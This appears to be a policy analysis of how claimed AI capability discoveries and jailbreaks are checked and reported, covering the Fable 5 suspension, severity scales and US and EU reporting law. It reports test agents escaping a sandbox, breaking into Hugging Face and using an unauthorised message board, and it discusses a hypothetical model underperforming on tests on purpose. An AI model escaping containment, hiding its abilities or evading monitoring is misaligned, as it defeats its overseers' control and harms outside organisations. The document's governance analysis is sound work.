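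People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. One told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat. An official told Axios that talks had already gone on for hours that morning. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence and said that other publicly available models could find the same flaws.

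By then the Commerce Department had imposed export controls barring foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using either model without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the restrictions the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

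Amazon's finding may not have been the government's only reason for acting. The National Security Agency (NSA) had wanted emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The public didn't know at first which finding had alarmed the government. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) mentions that AISI separately announced on 9 June that it had got past Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours.

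Few people could check Amazon's claim, because its paper was not public. Anthropic showed the paper to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software vulnerabilities, who described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into working test scripts. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work.

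Anthropic then tested other models over about two weeks. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

| Question | Answer for Amazon's finding |
|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Yes, Anthropic agrees that Fable 5 identified the flaws |
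| Can others repeat it? | Apparently, since Anthropic could measure how often a new filter stopped the method |
| Is it due to the model? | Partly. People did several steps by hand, and some of the flaws were already public |
| Does it exceed the baseline? | No, Anthropic had already said that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking |
| Does it exceed what other tools can do? | No, weaker models found the same flaws |
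| Would it matter to a real attacker? | Probably not much, because the flaws were known, planted or easy to find |

Amazon had found a safeguard failure, not a new capability. But Anthropic's tests don't fully address the government's worry. If the flaws are easy enough for every model to find, finding them doesn't show whether the same method would also have let users find the difficult flaws that only Mythos can. A checker could try the method on some of those difficult flaws. Anthropic concluded that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, but its post doesn't report such a test, and the company had an obvious interest in getting its model back on sale.

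On 26 June, the government allowed a small group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on its future models and report malicious activity. The government can bring the controls back if the company doesn't keep these commitments.

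### Anthropic's four severity criteria

When the Fable 5 dispute began, AI companies and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It uses four criteria:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
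- ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

The scores add up to a severity level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding counts as informational. Amazon's finding would presumably have been in this category.

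Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have scored high. One that did so today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Capability gain applies to capability discoveries as well as jailbreaks, since it covers the same thing as the fifth question above. Breadth also applies, because breaking into 140 different applications is more worrying than breaking into the same one 140 times. Ease of weaponisation applies if the discovery depends on a scaffold. M would score high if anyone could download and run the firm's scaffold, and low if the firm's engineers had to adjust it for every target.

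Discoverability is harder to apply. It makes sense for abilities that need a secret scaffold or an unusual trick, but some need neither. The people who solved historical ciphers with GPT-6 Astra mostly just asked it to solve them. Such an ability would automatically have to get the highest score. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a rival scale with a criterion that may be more useful here. That criterion is whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer, for a longer conversation, or for long tasks that an agent does by itself. Much of the danger in M's hacking ability depends on the last of these.

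The rule about zero gain is reasonable for a jailbreak, because fixing one model achieves little when attackers can use another. It would be a poor test of what developers must report, because if several developers' models all gained the same ability, each developer could score its own model at zero.

Severity also has to be kept separate from certainty. A scale like this one measures how bad a finding would be if true, so a frightening rumour could score higher than a modest result that three laboratories have confirmed.

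### How much a passed check proves

No check is perfect, so a regulator needs to know roughly how far to trust one. Suppose that 20% of claimed discoveries are true, and that a laboratory's check passes 90% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones. These figures are invented because nobody has good data on real claims.

Out of 100 claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. The check passes 18 of the true ones (90% of 20) and 12 of the false ones (15% of 80). So 18 of the 30 claims that pass (60%) are true. A second laboratory then checks those 30 claims independently, with the same accuracy.

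| | True claims left | False claims left | Chance that a remaining claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After passing one check | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| After passing two checks | 16.2 | 1.8 | 90% |

The second check raises the figure to 90% only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both laboratories use the same faulty scoring program, the 12 false claims may pass again, which would leave the figure at about 60%. The second laboratory should therefore write its own scoring program and preferably use new tasks.

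Using two checks instead of one also rejects more of the true claims. Nearly four of the original 20 fail one of the two checks, so a regulator should keep a record of failed claims in case somebody brings better evidence.

In AISLE's experiment, six models flagged the flawed code every time, but they also flagged the repaired code two thirds of the time, so a flag was weak evidence of a flaw. If 20% of the functions in a program were flawed, and the models flagged sound functions at the same two-thirds rate, only about 27% of their reports would be right, compared with 20% if they flagged functions at random. Repaired code may be an unusually hard case, because it looks so much like the flawed version.

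### Who can do the checking

The developer can usually check a claim fastest because it has the exact version of the model, a variant without refusals, and records of what customers have done. But it has the most to lose if the claim is true. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to play the reports down. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence that a jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

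Even good programmes for reporting jailbreaks can make findings harder to check. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that concern biological and chemical weapons, but participants need permission to discuss their findings elsewhere. It isn't clear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that concern hacking, which doesn't have this restriction.

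Government institutes have less reason to protect one company, and they can compare models from several. AISI, for example, ran Mythos and GPT-5.5 through the same simulated attack. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to set up a permanent process for jailbreaks, in which they would repeat each reported attack, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity and decide what to make public. The same process could handle capability discoveries. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Fable 5, so a developer might reasonably want a second opinion from someone who doesn't report to the same officials.

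To check the claim about M, an outside laboratory would need the version the firm tested, with the safeguards on and then off. It would also need the firm's scaffold, the 200 applications and the complete record of every run, including failures. Five attempts at each application come to 1,000 runs, which would cost about $10,000 at the $10 or so per run that AISI and Irregular paid. Access is more likely than cost to be the problem, because the developer would have to provide the version without safeguards, and the firm may not want to share software it sells.

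Anthropic has promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. Even with a promise of testing before release, a government laboratory may not have staff and access ready when somebody makes a claim afterwards.

### What to do while the check is running

If the claim is true, each day of checking gives attackers another day to use the capability. GPT-5.6 Sol needed less than five hours to turn one software patch into a working exploit, so a few days can matter. But restricting a model because of a false claim also does harm. When Fable 5 went offline, the British politician Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, SiliconANGLE reported. Security staff who used the models to find and fix flaws also lost access.

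The regulator can weigh these two harms before it knows whether the claim is true. Suppose that leaving a truly dangerous ability unrestricted would do four times as much damage per day as restricting the model. Restriction is then worthwhile if the claim is more than 25% likely to be true. In the example above, an unchecked claim, at 20%, would fall just short, and a claim that had passed one check would be well over. Withdrawing the model completely does more damage than restricting it. If leaving the ability unrestricted would do only 1.25 times as much damage as withdrawal, the regulator would need to be more than 80% sure, which would take two checks.

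A measure with only minor drawbacks can start immediately. If blocking one type of request would do a twentieth as much harm as it might prevent, it is worth doing when the chance of preventing that harm is just over 5%. The developer of M could block new customers' requests to attack websites, or monitor the heaviest users more closely, and lift the restriction if the claim turned out to be false. These measures would not work for an open-weight model.

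A first comparison for Fable 5 would not have taken long. Anthropic had already tried the flaws on other models by the evening of 12 June. A government laboratory with Amazon's paper and access to the same models could probably have repeated that work over the weekend, while Anthropic blocked the method. The models were offline for almost three weeks.

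## Whether United States law requires a report

Even if the claim about Model M passes every check, M's developer probably wouldn't have to report it to any authority in the United States. Three states have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition doesn't cover the discovery of a capability by itself. Congress has passed no equivalent law.

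### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is the only one of the three state laws already in force. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027: New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final wording comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three define a critical safety incident the same way, but their reporting deadlines differ.

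| Law | Deadline for a report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours after the developer has such facts | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

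If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The "reasonable belief" wording in the New York and Illinois laws means a developer can't delay a report by confirming an incident slowly.

The three states' laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

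But the statutes cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, which may leave out some of the strongest ones. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier. The statutes count the later stages of training, but Kaplan's figure already includes them, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, so counting them doesn't bring these models over the threshold. For models below it, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report even an incident that kills hundreds of people. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a covered model.

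If M is above the line, its developer has to report four kinds of incident:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- the developer loses control of the model, "causing death or bodily injury"
- the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

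A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

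### Why a capability discovery falls outside

The first three categories don't apply because the security firm attacked only practice websites, so nobody was hurt. Two of them would not apply even if someone had been hurt, because nobody tampered with M's weights, and nobody lost control of M, since it did what the firm told it to do.

The fourth category doesn't require any harm, but it does require the model to have deceived its developer. M may have tricked a login page, but it did not trick its developer. If the firm had used a jailbreak to get past M's refusals, that wouldn't qualify either, because the firm rather than the model would have got around the developer's controls.

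The other two elements are easier to meet. The exception for tests wouldn't apply, because the firm's evaluation was designed to bring out hacking, not deception. The firm could argue that the result demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, particularly if hospitals and power companies use similar software. But the definition requires all the elements to be present. Even if a laboratory proved that a released model could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, the developer would not have to report it under this definition if the model had not used deception.

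None of the 12 outside findings counted earlier would have met the definition either, even if the laws had existed at the time and all the models had been large enough.

A discovery might have to be reported in the unusual case where it shows that the model deceived its developer. Suppose M had recognised its developer's tests and failed the hacking tasks on purpose, and the developer worked this out after the security firm's result. The developer could still argue that a capability test is neither a "control" nor "monitoring", terms the statutes don't define.

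The definition is also narrow once harm has occurred. If criminals used M to shut down a hospital's systems and ten patients died, the attack would not meet the threshold of more than 50 people. If more than 50 died, the developer could argue that M had acted under meaningful human supervision because the criminals directed the attack. The developer might therefore have no duty to report an attack that is clearly an incident in the ordinary sense of the word.

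The laws also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". A swap test could help show whether M's contribution was material.

### The Hugging Face breach

A much more alarming event in July 2026 may have fallen outside the definition too. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible.

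*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each element of the definition and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the definition's fourth category could still apply.

They thought the agents might have used deception, since they had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents might just have used every means available, and the public didn't yet know whether they had tried to hide their actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. This strengthens the case that the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it doesn't settle whether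 they deceived anyone.

The exception for tests probably didn't apply. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that OpenAI meant it to provoke an attack on a real company.

They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish. Better hacking skills make an agent potentially more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and this breach was far less serious than an event that kills dozens of people or costs a billion dollars. This element may be easier to satisfy than they suggest, because the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without human supervision, and OpenAI's agents had carried one out against a real company. Still, a developer that preferred not to report would have a respectable legal argument.

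Arnold and Llerena also point out a circular problem. Somebody usually has to investigate an event to know whether it involved deception or increased the risk of a catastrophe, but an incident report is supposed to give the government the information to start investigating. They would instead require a report when information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks.

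California might not have learned much even from a mandatory report. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event was connected with the developer's internal use of the model. Neither SB 53 nor the OECD's form has an item for the scaffold or the token budget.

### How the definition became narrower

M's ability would easily have qualified as a "dangerous capability" under an earlier version of SB 53. The term included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in July 2025.

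But the July version did not require developers to report the discovery of a dangerous capability. The term appeared in the definition of catastrophic risk, and developers had to report such a risk only once it had led to harm. The July version did cover several kinds of incident that the final law leaves out.

| Part of SB 53 | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the weights | Reportable without any harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
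| Loss of control | Death, injury or financial damage | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception by the model | Reportable without evidence of increased risk | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Cyberattacks that count towards a catastrophic risk | The model attacks or assists an attacker | The model attacks without meaningful human supervision |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

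Only the last change broadened the law. Removing "assist" probably matters most for hacking discoveries, because outsiders often show that a model can help a person carry out an attack.

The legislature made several of these changes in early September, shortly before the final votes. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a later analysis by the California Legislature, the amendments incorporated "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

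In July, the Assembly committee had proposed requiring developers to set capability thresholds, disclose when their models exceeded them, and document what they did in response. Depending on the exact wording, this might have covered a model found to exceed a threshold only after its release. The final law requires large developers to describe their thresholds and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, but it does not separately require them to announce that a model has crossed a threshold.

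The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still thought the September version went too far. They complained that developers might not know all the facts within 15 days. They also wanted the law to exempt developers from obligations for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The legislature didn't add that exemption. It would have been significant because somebody other than the developer often does the fine-tuning that leads to a capability discovery.

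New York started with a broader definition. Under the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, a safety incident did not have to cause any harm if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025). Those words seem to describe the security firm's result well, but the bill applied them only to certain kinds of incident, such as stolen weights, unauthorised use of a model or a critical failure of the developer's controls. A researcher who broke a safeguard to reveal a dangerous ability might therefore have triggered a report, while a paying customer who revealed one with a better scaffold probably would not have.

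Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. In the compromise, New York adopted much of California's wording, including the four categories. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and the new office, which they listed among the law's advantages over California's in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

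Both legislatures nevertheless wrote that incident reports would help the government "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. That purpose covers capability discoveries much better than the definition does. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally. A judge could use this requirement to settle the meaning of an unclear word such as "controls", but could hardly use it to add a fifth category.

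### Other duties that might bring a discovery to light

The three laws also require developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A system card can serve as this report.

The developer must publish another report if it releases a "substantially modified version" of the model. A security firm's new scaffold doesn't modify M, so the firm's discovery wouldn't require a new report. The developer might have to publish one if it responded by retraining M, but if it only put a new filter in front of M, it could probably argue that the model was unchanged. Developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide what counts as a substantial modification.

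None of the three laws requires a developer to correct a transparency report that was accurate when published but later turned out to be wrong. New York can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information, but only if the information is in a separate statement about the developer's ownership and contact details. Under all three laws, a developer that learns more after its first incident report "may" file an amended one but doesn't have to.

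Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028 to check whether they have complied with the law's transparency rules. Since those rules don't require updates, an auditor would have no obvious reason to treat an outdated capability claim as a violation. Illinois also wants risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that people can verify claims about models more easily. This could at least help outsiders notice an outdated claim.

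The ban on false statements is more useful. Under all three laws, a developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its frontier models. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake in M's January report would be legal. But if the developer confirmed the security firm's result in April and then told a customer in May that M could not carry out serious attacks without human help, it would be hard to call that statement reasonable.

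The developer could avoid this problem by saying nothing. But the laws don't say whether keeping an old statement online counts as making it again, so leaving the January report on its website could still be a violation. A cautious lawyer might advise adding a correction. However, the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, and reporting a score on 200 practice websites may not count as one.

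Large developers must also follow their own safety frameworks, and California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. If the discovery shows that M has reached a capability threshold, the developer may have to add the protections it promised for that level. The developer could meet this duty without telling the state about the discovery. A developer could promise in its framework to report capability discoveries, and the state could then enforce that promise. But developers write these frameworks themselves and can change them, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

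Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of frontier models. If M's developer uses M to write its own software, the discovery might lead to a new assessment and appear in the next summary. The duty does not cover risk from customers, who are more likely to misuse M's hacking ability. New York's office may pass the summaries to other governments, but the sharing provisions in the California and Illinois laws mention incident reports and not these summaries, so the summaries might stay with the agency that receives them. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions on sharing because the federal government is usually better placed to deal with threats to national security.

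Finally, an employee could report the discovery. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, and the developer must not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but New York's RAISE Act does not, according to the firm's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

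This protection allows employees to speak but does not require them to. It also leaves out most of the people who discover capabilities. The July version of SB 53 would have protected contractors and barred developers from using contracts to silence companies that help them assess catastrophic risks. Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, might have benefited. The September amendments removed contractors, and the final law covers only the developer's own employees.

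Members of the public, including security firms, may send reports to all three states. But the official channels are for critical safety incidents, and the agencies are required to review only developers' reports.

New York could close some of these gaps without a new law. The RAISE Act lets its new office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would support safety and transparency. A rule on capability discoveries seems to fit that purpose, given what the legislature wrote about emerging capabilities. A developer might argue in court that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition of an incident. The office could reduce that risk by requiring developers to update their transparency reports, without changing the definition.

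### Federal law

The federal government came closest to requiring such reports in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule for developers that trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have had to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions, including about the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously.

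The proposal defined the models it covered partly by what they could do. A covered model had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it did. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model counted even if safeguards prevented users from accessing these abilities. This definition would have suited capabilities discovered after release, since it allowed for what people might later get a model to do.

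But the definition determined which models the rule covered, and reports were due on a fixed schedule. The government might have learned about M's ability months after the security firm did, and perhaps only if the developer had repeated the test. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training compute a model needs to be covered, as Crowell & Moring note. Early access could improve the baseline, because government testers might find abilities that the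 developer had missed, but they can't know what outsiders will discover after release.

Companies in the voluntary framework may have agreed to report later findings as well, but the public can't easily check. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. The government can also act on an informal tip, as it did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5, but it can't count on receiving one.

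Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that Congress is considering. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The application could give the regulator a dated record of what the developer expected, but the regulator would have to decide before most outsiders had tried the model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might hear about a discovery like the security firm's without waiting for a formal report. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions that affect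 other people. This liability would not cover M's case, because M did what the firm asked and harmed nobody.

A regulator's power to block dangerous models is of limited use after release unless someone tells the regulator about newly discovered capabilities. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act soon, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to comply with the states' rules on critical safety incidents in the meantime.

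## The European Union's route: updating the risk report

In the European Union, M's developer might well have to tell a regulator about the security firm's result, even though nobody was hurt. It would do this by correcting the risk report it submitted before M's release, not by reporting an incident.

Developers have two channels for reporting to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The Act requires them to report serious incidents, which by definition involve harm. Developers who sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for showing how they comply with the Act, must also keep their risk report, called the Model Report, up to date.

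Both channels concern models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the amount in the American state laws. This lower threshold may cover some of the strong Claude models that those laws miss. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that it would apply to only five to 15 companies, but they warned in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

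### When a model has done harm

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

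The word "indirectly" allows for a long chain of causes, but the chain must end in harm. The security firm broke into practice websites, which harmed no one, so its test was not a serious incident, however alarming the result.

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

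| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough for a report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the developer can omit information from the first report if it records that the information is missing.

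A developer could argue that a cybersecurity break-in counts only if it leads to one of the harms listed in the Act. The second row might seem to cover a break-in that does no further damage, but the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording, and the Act's list doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches.

OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. It filed no report about RubyGems, an online software registry that outside security researchers say its agents targeted in May 2026. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit any flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack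 was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If it is unclear which attacks on real organisations count as serious incidents, a demonstration on practice websites is unlikely to count.

### What the developer must write before release

Measure 7.2 of the Code requires the developer to justify in its Model Report why the model's systemic risk is acceptable, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. M's developer could use the limit from its January entry as one of these conditions. The justification would then no longer hold if anyone got M to solve 134 of the 200 applications within the stated effort, which outsiders could check.

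The developer also has to define measurable risk levels in terms of what models can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, the developer must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments and later improvements in capability. It must describe this margin in the report. A general warning that test scores are lower bounds, like the one in OpenAI's system cards, would not be enough.

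The AI Office also gets more evidence than readers of a system card usually do. The developer must provide all test results that bear on the risk, explain how it elicited the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, to reduce the risk that a test underestimates the model's capabilities or that the model hides them. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also match the software in which people are expected to use it, including software they know people already use with similar models.

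This would have been a demanding standard for GPT-5, since XBOW was openly using rival companies' models in its hacking software. OpenAI didn't have XBOW's private code, but the Code calls only for an equivalent scaffold. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that nobody would use GPT-5 in the same way.

### Noticing a discovery after release

Measure 3.5 requires developers to keep gathering information about a model's capabilities while it is on the market. They can collect feedback from users, pay for reports of flaws, watch public forums or support outside research. A developer that did this properly would almost certainly notice an announcement like XBOW's.

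Developers must also give an "adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. This access would remove one of the main obstacles to checking the claim about M. But the Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, and developers choose them using criteria they write and publish themselves.

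A developer must not retaliate against these evaluators for testing its model or publishing what they find, as long as they avoid certain kinds of harm and follow its disclosure procedure. The developer can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. The promise not to retaliate seems to cover only evaluators, so an ordinary customer who discovers a capability may not be protected.

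### When the Model Report has to change

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

- one of the conditions that the developer listed before release has come true
- the model's capabilities have changed materially, for example through further training, additional tools or more computation
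- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new developments, such as much better testing methods, suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate

If M's developer used the limit of 134, the listed condition has clearly been met, because the firm got M to solve 140. It doesn't matter that nobody was hurt.

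The last example is the most useful one for capability discoveries in general, because it covers findings that don't contradict any earlier statement. Irregular's harder test, which showed that GPT-5.5 could already find severe flaws in real products, was the kind of improvement in testing that the Code describes. But OpenAI was already applying its High-level safeguards. If the justification for GPT-5.5 relied on those safeguards and not on any weakness in the model, it may still have held after the finding. Whether a result requires an update may therefore depend less on how impressive it is than on whether the developer had relied on the model being unable to do that particular thing.

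If the firm's scaffold also works with other companies' models, each company that has signed the Code has to ask whether its own justification still holds.

An update involves much more work than an incident report. The developer has to redo its risk assessment, although it can keep the parts that are still appropriate. If it finds the risk is no longer acceptable, it must add safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. The discovery can also affect the developer's obligations for its other models. Suppose the developer had skipped some tests on a smaller model because that model was no more dangerous than M. If M no longer qualifies as a safe model for comparison, the developer has six months to find another one or run the tests it skipped.

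### How long an update takes

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish updating its risk report before customers get the new version, but when a problem is discovered, the developer only has to finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it.

Measure 7.7 then requires the developer to give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of the report being "confirmed". Under the Code, a report is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the developer's own procedures require. The only fixed deadline in the process therefore starts when the developer's managers approve the report.

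In M's case, the developer heard from the firm on 12 April 2027 and repeated the result by 26 April. Suppose new tests then take 20 business days, which the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. They would end on 24 May, ignoring public holidays. If the managers approve the update two weeks later, on 7 June, the developer must give it to the AI Office by 14 June, nine weeks after first hearing from the firm.

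Now suppose that the developer had learned on 12 April that criminals had used M to attack a hospital, with serious and irreversible disruption.

| | Discovery without harm | Attack on a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The justification in the Model Report is materially undermined | M's involvement leads to serious and irreversible disruption |
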